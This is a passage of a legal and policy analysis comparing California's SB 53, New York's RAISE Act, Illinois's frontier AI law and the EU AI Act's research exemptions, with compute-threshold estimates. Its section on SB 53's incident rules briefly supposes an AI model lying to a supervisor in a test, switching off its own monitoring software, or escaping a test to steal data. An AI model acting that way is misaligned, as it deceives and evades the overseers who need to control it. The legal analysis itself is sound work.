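According to the law's findings, the legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". This doesn't quite justify the revenue test, because a company that trains with more than 10^26 operations may be small but is hardly behind the frontier. The law itself treats revenue as a stand-in for resources. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" ones. The department could reasonably recommend counting the money a company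 raises or spends. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, which was one of the experts' tests. The legislature would have to make any changes the department recommends.

SB 53 also revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster, on much the same terms as in SB 1047. A consortium must plan it by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money.

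### Research exceptions inside the definitions

SB 53 has no section on research, but several of its definitions leave research out.

The definition of "deploy" is the most useful to researchers. Deploying means making a frontier model available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only in-house has not deployed it. A company also has not deployed a model if it gives outsiders access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This exception covers a contractor who helps train the model and an outside laboratory that tests it. It doesn't cover a university chemist who uses the model to look for new drugs, because the chemist is neither developing nor evaluating it. The company would have to publish a transparency report before or when it gave the chemist access.

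The word "primary" makes this exception looser than the EU's scientific research exemption, which requires research to be the sole purpose. A company could give a model to several thousand paying customers and call this an evaluation. That claim would be weak if the customers mostly used the model for their ordinary work, but the law doesn't limit how many customers can take part or for how long.

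Another exception covers deception during testing. A "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a company sets up a fake office to test whether its model will lie to a supervisor, and the model lies, the company doesn't have to report it. Without this exception, the companies that tested most thoroughly for deception would have the most incidents to report, which would discourage testing.

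The exception is fairly narrow. If a company is testing a model's programming and the model unexpectedly switches off the software that monitors it, the test was not designed to elicit deception, so the company may have to report it. The exception also doesn't apply to the other three kinds of incident, which all involve actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or injury
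- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury

A company must report these incidents even if they happen during research. But if a model escapes from a test and only steals data or damages computers, the incident might not meet any of these definitions unless the damage is catastrophic.

### Risk from internal use

SB 53's duty to deal with risk from internal use is the most important part of the law for the company in Case C, which uses an unreleased model to build the next one. In its framework, a large frontier developer must describe how it assesses and manages that risk, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

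These duties apply whether or not the internal use is research. They don't depend on the model's purpose, so the company can't avoid them by calling its work science or the model a prototype.

SB 53's rules on internal use are still much weaker than SB 1047's, which would have stopped some internal use until the developer had assessed the model. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and then requires the company to follow it. The company must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if it notifies the state in writing. But the law doesn't specify how often the company must assess risk or what an assessment must contain. A company that commits to one assessment a year may have little to report in the other three quarters.

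The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. That probably makes companies more candid, but outside researchers can't check the summaries.

### New York: a university clause that survived a rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The original act excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of a large developer, to the extent that they were doing academic research. It also said that if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties.

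This made it harder for a company to use a university as a front. But the rule applied only to a complete transfer, so the duties might not have passed to the company if the university kept the right to use the model in teaching.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the act as a whole. City & State New York (2025) reported that she proposed a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened before she signed the act in December. She signed on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of the text the next year. In her memorandum, she complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

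The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of its definitions from SB 53, including the two thresholds and the exceptions for evaluation. It keeps the university clause, now as a separate exception for "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". Read strictly, this excludes research that only uses AI. A computer scientist who trains a model to study how models learn is clearly exempt, while a chemist who trains one to study chemistry has a weaker claim. The act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides shared computing to New York's universities, without any condition about academic research.

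The rule on transfers is gone. The closest remaining provision requires large developers to renew a filing with the state when ownership of a frontier model changes. A company that buys a finished frontier model from a university has not trained it, so the company may not be a frontier developer. This could help a buyer that has never trained a frontier model, but it matters little for the biggest companies, which already count because of their other models. The state could argue that the buyer "initiated" the training if it ordered the work, or that a university training a model for a customer was not doing academic research.

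The rewrite made two other changes that affect research:

- **Internal use.** In the bill as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, "deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, with exceptions for purposes such as training it. Using a model to build its successor would probably have counted as deployment. Under the final definition, only access for third parties counts.
- **Distilled models.** The original act also covered smaller models that developers train to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation. The final version leaves them out, according to MultiState. This helps academics, who can afford distillation more easily than training a large model from scratch.

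The rewrite kept the original act's deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The university clause protects only institutions in New York, although the act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Stanford, unlike Columbia, would not be exempt if it trained a frontier model that New Yorkers used. MultiState thinks the act's geographical limit could help it survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine restricting state laws that burden trade between states. The university clause might weaken that defence because it favours New York's own institutions.

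### Illinois: filings during development and outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to impose such duties (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

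The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, uses the same two thresholds as California and New York and has no exemption for universities. As in SB 1047, the definition of "person" covers private universities, such as the University of Chicago, but a public university, such as the University of Illinois, could argue that it is outside the law.

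The Illinois act helps researchers by adding the word "researching". Giving a third party access to a model is not deployment if the main purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". A linguist who wants to study how an unreleased model represents grammar has to argue in California that this is a kind of evaluation, but in Illinois it is plainly research on the model. The chemist who uses a model to look for drugs still doesn't qualify, because the model is not the subject of the research.

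Illinois defines a frontier developer less carefully than California does. Its definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, and computing used in the original training run counts toward that threshold. The definition does not explicitly require the person to have used that much computing themselves, so a strict reader could treat a university group that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model as a frontier developer. The legislature probably did not want this.

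From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, singles out Illinois for this rule, but New York's rewritten act has almost the same clause. In both states, a company could have to file while its model is still a research project.

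The filing lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It contains very little about research and nothing about what the model can do. The Illinois penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to file. As the Huxiu commentary points out, the main disclosures still depend on deployment, and states influence work before release mostly through the rules on internal use and audits.

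Illinois requires a large company to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference from the other two states. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and the act's other transparency rules. These include the rules on internal use, so the auditor will be able to see whether the company did the assessments it promised for models it never released.

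The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and make no copies. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The audit tests only whether the company followed its own rules, so a company whose framework barely mentions internal research could pass without doing much about it.

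### Federal law

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law itself, but Congress can override one, a valid federal regulation sometimes can, and a court can strike one down or block it. MultiState (2025) had suggested that coordination between states could make their laws easier to defend against a federal challenge. Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) that the three states had created what is essentially a national framework "even without federal action". Levi and colleagues instead see a growing patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right, because the three states have identical thresholds but different research exemptions.

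SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a court struck down one part, any parts that could work without it would stay in force.

All three laws also let a developer follow federal rules in place of state requirements, if the state accepts those rules. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, and New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if they required equivalent audits. Congress could still override the act without requiring such audits.

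If Congress blocked the three laws without replacing them, universities would gain little, because the laws hardly affect them now. Frontier companies would no longer have to tell these states about risks from models they use in-house, and the Illinois audits would never begin.

### Cases A, C and D

In the table, the company in Case C has revenue above $500 million. The New York and Illinois columns show how those states' laws apply once they take effect.

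| Case | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. University uploads a model's weights** | Not covered, because the model is far below 10^26 operations. | Not covered, because the model is too small, and a New York university doing AI research is exempt anyway. | Not covered, but only because the model is too small. |
| **C. Frontier company uses an unreleased model to build the next one** | Partly covered, because the company must manage risk from internal use and send summaries, but owes no transparency report without deployment. | Partly covered as in California, and the company must also file a disclosure statement if it develops or operates the model in the state. | Partly covered as in New York, and an outside auditor checks the company's compliance from 2028. |
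| **D. Rich start-up with little revenue trains above 10^26 operations** | Lightly covered, because it is a frontier developer but not a large one. | Lightly covered for the same reason, with only 72 hours to report incidents. | Lightly covered for the same reason, with no filing or audit. |

The outcome in Case A would change if the university trained a much larger model. Uploading the weights would then count as deployment, since anyone could use them. The revenue test counts all revenue, not just AI revenue, and a big research university with tuition fees, grants and a hospital can take in far more than $500 million a year. It could therefore be a large frontier developer, required to write a framework and liable to fines, without selling any AI. The experts had warned that size thresholds could affect established organisations in this way. New York's clause would protect its own universities,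 but California and Illinois have no equivalent.

The start-up in Case D, by contrast, doesn't have to write a framework or report on internal use, because the billions of dollars it may have from investors don't count as revenue. None of the three laws' main penalty clauses applies to it.

A start-up could also combine Cases C and D by training a frontier model and using it only for its own research. It would not have to produce a transparency report because it would not deploy the model, and its revenue would be too low to require summaries of risk from internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, protect safety staff who speak up. Keeping the model in-house would also help keep its revenue low, so the company could stay in this position for as long as its investors kept funding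 it.

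## How far the EU exemptions protect university research

Universities fall outside the American laws mainly because their models are small. Small size helps less in the EU, where the rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's purpose and have no size threshold. A professor who builds a small program to rank job applicants may therefore need an exemption more than one who trains a much larger model to study grammar.

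Four legal studies have examined how well the EU exemptions fit ordinary academic work. Wernick and Meding interpreted the AI Act's articles and recitals, applied them to everyday research practices, and drew a flowchart for researchers. They found that publishing a model or system can end its exemption. Their paper first appeared in June 2025 as *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* and was published under a new title in 2026 at ICML, a major conference. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) did a similar analysis for medicine, using hypothetical hospital scenarios. They found that the exemptions depend on unclear distinctions between research and commerce and between the laboratory and the clinic.

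Law professor Michèle Finck published the editorial *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* in *GRUR International* in October 2025. According to a summary from the University of Tübingen, she finds the exemptions ambiguous and hard to apply, which leaves researchers unsure when the Act covers their work. Bizzaro and Napolitano, writing in the *BioLaw Journal*, call the exemptions conceptually incoherent, based only on their reading of the text.

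The four studies largely agree, but they are not independent. Finck works at the same university as Wernick and Meding, who cite her, and Bizzaro and Napolitano cite all three. None of the studies surveyed researchers or followed a real project.

### Case A: uploading a model

The university group in Case A uploads the weights of its language model for anyone to download. The pre-market exemption covers the work until the group places the model on the market, which requires supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity".

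An upload is clearly a supply, and recital 97 lists direct downloads among the ways to place a model on the market. The dispute is about whether a university's upload is a commercial activity.

Wernick and Meding think a university's work can count as "commercial activity", because they read the phrase as covering professional activity in general. They draw on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, under which each case is judged on factors such as how regularly somebody supplies products, what the products are like, and what the supplier intends. A non-profit body can act commercially, but a charity or hobbyist who supplies products only occasionally normally does not. Wernick and Meding add that the Act allows a public body to be a provider and excludes personal, non-professional use.

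Those last two points prove little. A public body can become a provider by building a system for its own use without placing it on the market, so being a provider doesn't make its uploads commercial. The exclusion for non-professional use covers users of AI systems, not suppliers. By the Blue Guide's factors, a group that has nothing to sell and uploads one model with one paper is more like a charity that supplies products occasionally than a business. A laboratory that releases a new version every few months and helps companies build on it would have a much weaker argument that its uploads are non-commercial.

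The group would not need this argument if the scientific research exemption covered publication, but scholars disagree on whether it does. Meszaros and colleagues treat a system as exempt if its developers made it solely for research and put it into service or placed it on the market solely for that purpose. Wernick and Meding point out that Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service. The wording supports Wernick and Meding's reading, especially since Article 2(8) mentions both steps.

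Wernick and Meding also cite a dictionary definition of research as systematic investigation, and suggest that this may not include uploading the results. This argument is less convincing, because other scientists often need the model to check the findings. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom, and a court could use it to interpret the exemption more broadly. Wernick and Meding reject that argument because they think the Act's exemptions already protect science. But a court is most likely to turn to the Charter when an exemption is unclear.

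An open licence reduces a research group's duties under the EU AI Act but doesn't necessarily remove them all. Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or have special transparency duties, as chatbots do. For general-purpose models, an open licence removes the duty to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, provided the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training content.

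| What the group publishes | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Training code without a trained model | Normally no duties, because the code is neither a model nor a finished system |
| Weights of a model that does one narrow task | Normally no duties, because the high-risk rules apply to systems |
| Weights of a general-purpose model, under a restrictive licence | If the upload is commercial: documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary |
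| Weights of a general-purpose model, under an open licence | If the upload is commercial: a copyright policy and a training summary |
| A website that ranks real job applicants | If the release is commercial: all the high-risk duties from December 2027, even under an open licence |

Wernick and Meding's main practical advice is to publish models rather than systems, because of the difference between the second and last rows. They also suggest stating that the model is solely for scientific research and not for high-risk uses, allowing access only for research, and requiring downloaders to accept that any other use may make them the provider.

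They admit that it is unclear how far a contract can reduce a provider's liability, and that a disclaimer won't help if misuse is easy to foresee. The advice also works less well for general-purpose models, partly because a research-only licence does not count as open source under the Commission's guidelines on those models. If the group in Case A followed the advice, it could lose the benefit of an open licence in exchange for a disclaimer of uncertain value.

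Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt qualifying work from the whole AI Act, including its list of bans. A group that studies a manipulative system in the laboratory should therefore be exempt, although privacy law and other EU rules still apply. Wernick and Meding go too far when they argue that the research exemptions do not cover banned practices, so even in-house research on them could be illegal. Their examples of such research include a well-known database of faces and a paper on facial recognition.

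### Case B: from old scans to patients

The university hospital in Case B is testing its diagnostic system on patients. Such a project usually moves from old records to live data and then to treatment decisions, and its legal position changes on the way.

| Stage | Who sees the system's predictions | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Old scans in a laboratory | Researchers | Exempt before release |
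| Live scans in "silent mode" | Researchers, but not the treating doctors | Unclear, but probably real-world testing |
| A trial on consenting patients | Treating doctors | Real-world testing |
| Routine care | Treating doctors | Put into service, so no longer exempt |

Silent mode is the hardest stage to classify. The system receives data from real patients, but it cannot affect their treatment because their doctors never see its predictions. Meszaros and colleagues argue that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, since a real-world test has to test the system for that purpose. If the system is meant for diagnosis, running it silently on the ward may count as a real-world test, but checking whether the hospital's cables and data transfers work probably doesn't.

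This interpretation follows the definition closely, but it could discourage silent trials, which let a hospital find errors before they can hurt anybody. If the hospital needs official approval and each patient's consent for the silent trial as well as the next stage, it may shorten the trial or skip it. Bizzaro and Napolitano would end the exemption whenever someone uses a system "in a real environment with real data". Real data alone cannot be enough to end it, because old scans are real data too.

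Once doctors see the predictions, the hospital needs to follow the rules for real-world testing. The wider rules, which cover medical devices, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. If the hospital then adopts the system for routine care, it has put the system into service.

The scientific research exemption would cover a university system that analyses cancer images only to study the disease, but not a hospital system whose purpose is to diagnose patients.

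Meszaros and colleagues could not settle whether the exemption covers a tool that a team starts building to detect skin cancer in patients but finishes purely for research. On a strict reading it does not, because the team did not develop the tool solely for science from the beginning. That would be an odd result, since an identical tool from a team that never considered patients would be exempt. A court could avoid it by judging the purpose from the time the team changed its plans.

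Meszaros and colleagues also describe ways in which a developer might disguise a real-world test:

- It could feed small amounts of live data into a supposed simulation.
- It could divide a diagnostic platform into several systems and get approval to test only one, while the others process the resulting data in the laboratory.
- It could collect data in Belgium and hire a company to test the model on patients in India.

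They think such schemes are unlikely to succeed because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU. That reasoning holds for the first two if the patients are in Europe, but it does not clearly hold for the third. The Act may not apply to the Indian test, in which case Indian patients would have to rely on Indian law. The company would still have to comply with the Act before selling the system in Europe.

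### Company money and later sales

Article 2(6) is easy to apply to research with a single purpose, but academics often work with companies, as Colonna had warned about the draft Act. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require a private partner even for projects with no foreseeable application. In their view, the deciding factor is whether the activity is exclusively scientific. Whether a body is public or private is only an indication, so a company could qualify for the exemption and a university could lose it.

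The European drug industry federation, EFPIA, argued that AI systems used solely for research and development of medicines are exempt, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. But use is only part of the test in Article 2(6), which also requires that the system was developed specifically for research. Kostov (2026) identifies a more basic problem with the Act, which is that it excludes science completely but may still protect too little of it because of the words "sole purpose".

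Suppose a university builds a model to study how tumours grow, and a spin-off company later wants to sell it to hospitals. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the research would lose its exemption retroactively, or whether the model could never be used outside research. The Act's wording does not require either result. The more sensible reading is that the earlier research stays exempt and the company must comply when it puts its product on the market.

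The company might lack the records it needs for that, because the university had no duty to keep them. Bizzaro and Napolitano think checking a trained model back to its origin would be practically impossible. The university could keep good records in case it later wants to sell the model, but it may lose the exemption if those records discuss a sale.

### The LAION rulings

Courts in Hamburg have already had to distinguish research from commerce in a copyright dispute. LAION, a German non-profit, published a free dataset of nearly 6 billion links to online images with descriptions. To check that the descriptions matched, it downloaded the images, including one by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued.

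EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. One is open to everybody, but copyright owners can opt their works out. The other is for research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries, and owners can't opt out of it. A body does not qualify as a research organisation if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

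The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It accepted that building a dataset could be scientific research, since others could use the dataset to gain knowledge. Companies also trained commercial models on the dataset, but this did not matter because LAION gave it to everyone for free. Some of LAION's members worked for AI companies, but Kneschke had not shown that a company controlled LAION or got the data on better terms. A higher court in Hamburg dismissed his appeal in December 2025, finding that both the research exception and the general mining exception applied.

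A study republished in Kangxin's *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training* criticises the first ruling for treating LAION as a research organisation without enough analysis. It also argues that the court confused data mining with AI training. According to the study, commercial developers may try to benefit from the research exception by working with bodies that qualify for it.

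The rulings do not bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, whose exemption has different wording. But the copyright test is easier to apply to mixed projects than the Act's "sole purpose" test, because control and preferential access leave evidence in contracts and company records. For example, the tumour project would pass if its industrial partner got the model at the same time and on the same terms as everyone else, but would probably fail if the partner controlled the project and got the model a year early.

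The test would also exempt some work that the AI Act should probably cover. It depends on who controls the research and who benefits, but not on how dangerous the result is, so a non-profit could give everyone equal access to a harmful system and still pass.

### The GDPR's wider idea of research

The Commission has proposed a broad definition of scientific research for the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Research would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could also further a commercial interest.

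If a court applied this definition to the AI Act, university projects with company partners would have a much stronger claim to the scientific research exemption, because a project could have scientific research as its sole purpose even if a sponsor hoped to profit. A frontier company could make the same argument about its own laboratory, although recital 25's distinction between scientific and "product-oriented" research would count against it.

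A broad definition of research is workable in the GDPR because the law exempts research from only some of its rules. A scientist may reuse personal data for a new study more easily than a shop may reuse it for marketing, but still needs safeguards such as using no more data than necessary. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts research from all of the Act's duties, so a mistake about what counts as science has bigger consequences.

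Bizzaro and Napolitano argue that the GDPR's research rules have seldom worked well in practice and that the safeguards created bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions and health research. A clear definition would therefore not be enough to help academics if its conditions were hard to meet.

### How heavy the burden is

The four studies arguably exaggerate the problem. The European Commission states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. A typical machine-learning paper tests a training method or a narrow model and does not offer a tool for hiring, policing or diagnosis. Even the provider of a general-purpose model with an open licence has only a few duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

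Universities are also unlikely targets of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and the Commission has little reason to spend its time on a professor's upload instead. For most other breaches, each member state decides how far authorities can fine its public bodies, so a public university might avoid a fine that a private one would have to pay.

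Wernick and Meding acknowledge another argument that the Act is a product safety law and universities do not make products. They answer that the Act also protects fundamental rights. It does, but that doesn't show that every research upload is covered, because the duties still depend on whether the AI is placed on the market or put into service.

None of the studies reports what a university has spent on complying with the Act or names a project that researchers abandoned because of it. Meszaros and colleagues state that they used no empirical data. Bizzaro and Napolitano assert that paperwork delays research and burdens small centres most. They cite Wernick and Meding, whose argument is also legal. The estimate of up to €400,000 in compliance costs, mentioned earlier, does not measure what universities spend.

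This doesn't prove that the burden is small. The main high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so universities have not yet had to pay to comply. Only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. If a university's lawyers persuade a research group not to upload a model, probably no one outside the university will know. A survey of European laboratories, or a count of their uploads before and after the duties begin, would be better evidence of the burden than further analysis of the Act's text.

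Conferences may also press researchers to comply with the AI Act before any regulator does. Wernick and Meding report that ICML's research ethics rules require compliance with the Act. A researcher submitting to ICML may therefore have to decide whether an upload is a "commercial activity", a question legal scholars disagree on.

### Guidance and proposed changes

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission announced eleven sets of guidelines on the AI Act for 2026. None of them is specifically about research, but the Commission also said there that it will make guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8) "a priority".

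The Commission started publishing draft guidance in May 2026, beginning with the transparency rules, according to NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689)* (2026). By early December, the Commission had apparently published no guidance on the two research exemptions.

Finck mainly asks for clearer guidance of this kind. Meszaros and colleagues want the guidance to define scientific research and real-world conditions, and to explain how to treat silent trials and how to tell when a system has moved from research into use. They would also require research projects with private partners to be more transparent, so that companies can't use a university to avoid the law. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask for standard models and "safe harbours", meaning conditions that guarantee a researcher's protection.

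Guidance could settle many of these questions in practice, including whether an occasional academic upload is commercial. But it would not bind the courts, and it could not remove the requirement in Article 2(6) that scientific research and development be a system's "sole" purpose.

Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the AI Act, or issue an authoritative interpretation of it, to confirm that researchers are free to publish. They also want public research institutions to get the same support as small businesses. They suggest labelling uploads as "pre-compliant research publications" to warn users that nobody has checked whether the model or system complies with the Act.

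The label would suit the group in Case A, which could publish its model without pretending it was a finished product. But Wernick and Meding also worry about publication at company laboratories, and a frontier developer could put the same label on a powerful model and release it to millions of people. They want to stop commercial developers from using the label to avoid their duties, but they do not explain how. The EU could limit the label to public institutions, which would exclude some genuine company research, or to models below a certain size.

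## Whether size thresholds separate universities from frontier developers

An exemption limited to small models protects universities without helping frontier companies only if universities train clearly smaller models than those companies do. For now, the threshold used by California, New York and Illinois separates the two groups. The gap is much narrower at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and some very capable commercial models were trained with less computing power than the largest academic model.

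### Who trains the largest models

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a list of models whose training probably took at least 10^25 operations. By mid-2025 it had found 33. OpenAI had made eight, Google six, Anthropic five, and nine other companies the rest. None came from a university. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

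These figures are rough. Many companies don't publish how much computation they used for training, so Epoch AI infers some totals from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also listed 22 models that might have exceeded 10^25 operations.

The numbers have surely grown since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030. For 2027, the lower end of the range looks more likely, because the forecast assumed that the yearly number of notable models would keep rising, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted fewer in 2025 than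 in 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

Universities build very few of the best-known models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, and academia alone made one. Tsinghua University contributed to four, at least three of them with a partner outside academia. The list is hand-picked and favours record-setting, widely used and highly cited models, so it leaves out most of the small models that academics build for a single paper.

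### Apertus against the thresholds

The best test from the university side is Apertus, an openly published language model. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, call it the first state-of-the-art language model from a fully open, publicly funded academic consortium. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the usual approximation gives:

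6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team's own estimate is slightly higher, at 6.74 × 10^24. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the same model on about 2 trillion more tokens, which adds roughly 8.4 × 10^23. The Commission treats successive stages of training as one model, so the total is now about 7.6 × 10^24, excluding the final fine-tuning.

| Legal level (FLOP) | Apertus, 2025 | Apertus 1.5, 2026 | Result |
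|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23, EU sign of a general-purpose model | 67 times the level | 76 times the level | Far above |
| 10^25, EU presumption of systemic risk | 67% of the level | 76% of the level | Below, but close |
| 10^26, California, New York and Illinois | 7% of the level | 8% of the level | Far below |

The lowest EU threshold therefore doesn't separate universities from companies. Apertus is a real example of Case A, the university that uploads a general-purpose model, and its makers published transparency documents based on the EU's template. This shows that an academic group can do the paperwork, but a professor with three doctoral students has far fewer resources than the Apertus group, which had about 100 named members, including two advisers from the law firm Vischer.

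Three more updates the size of the last one would take Apertus past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The consortium would then face the same presumption as OpenAI and, unless an exemption applied, the same extra duties.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations would be hard for a university to reach. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that their training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips of Alps, the Swiss public supercomputer, once everything worked. At that pace, 10^26 operations would take more than three and a half years on a machine that other scientists also need. Other countries also have public machines that can train language models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports training tests on Alps and on two supercomputers in the United States, Perlmutter and Frontier. By comparison, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing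 capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of peak speed, it could in principle do 10^26 operations in about two days.

Cheaper chips will weaken this protection even if academic budgets stay flat. The main Apertus run used about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If this continued and rental prices followed, the same $12 million would pay for 10^26 operations by around 2032. The American threshold would then start to cover academic consortia.

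### How a capable model stays below the line

Companies can build more capable models with the same number of computing operations. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in post-training, it learns to answer questions and solve problems. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Then they made post-training far more productive by teaching models to reason at length before answering.

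Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with round numbers. With the old methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new ones, $20 million and $2 million buy about the same performance. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. More computing doesn't guarantee a better model either. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

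Outsiders can't be sure which of these models passed 10^26. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold, but the estimate has low precision. According to a guess in the later article, GPT-4.5 used only slightly less training compute than Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26. That would put GPT-4.5 well above the threshold.

Any compute threshold that covers DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with open weights, would also cover Apertus, which used more than twice as much training compute. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so it takes much less compute to train.

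Academics and non-profits also benefit from efficient methods. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, got results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

Another way to stay below a threshold is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Suppose a company has a 500-billion-parameter model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The company uses it to write 1 trillion tokens of worked answers, and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them:

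- Writing the answers takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × (500 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 10^24.
- Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22.

If the company keeps the answers private, the EU's method counts both figures, for a total of about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, or a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI asks whether the total should also include the compute used to train the large model. Including it would close the loophole for companies, but a university that distilled a frontier model on a few dozen chips would then exceed every threshold.

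A developer can also start from a finished model. *Thomson* (2026), which continues the training of existing frontier models, reports about 4.6 × 10^23 operations for its largest model and concludes that the EU's systemic-risk duties do not apply.

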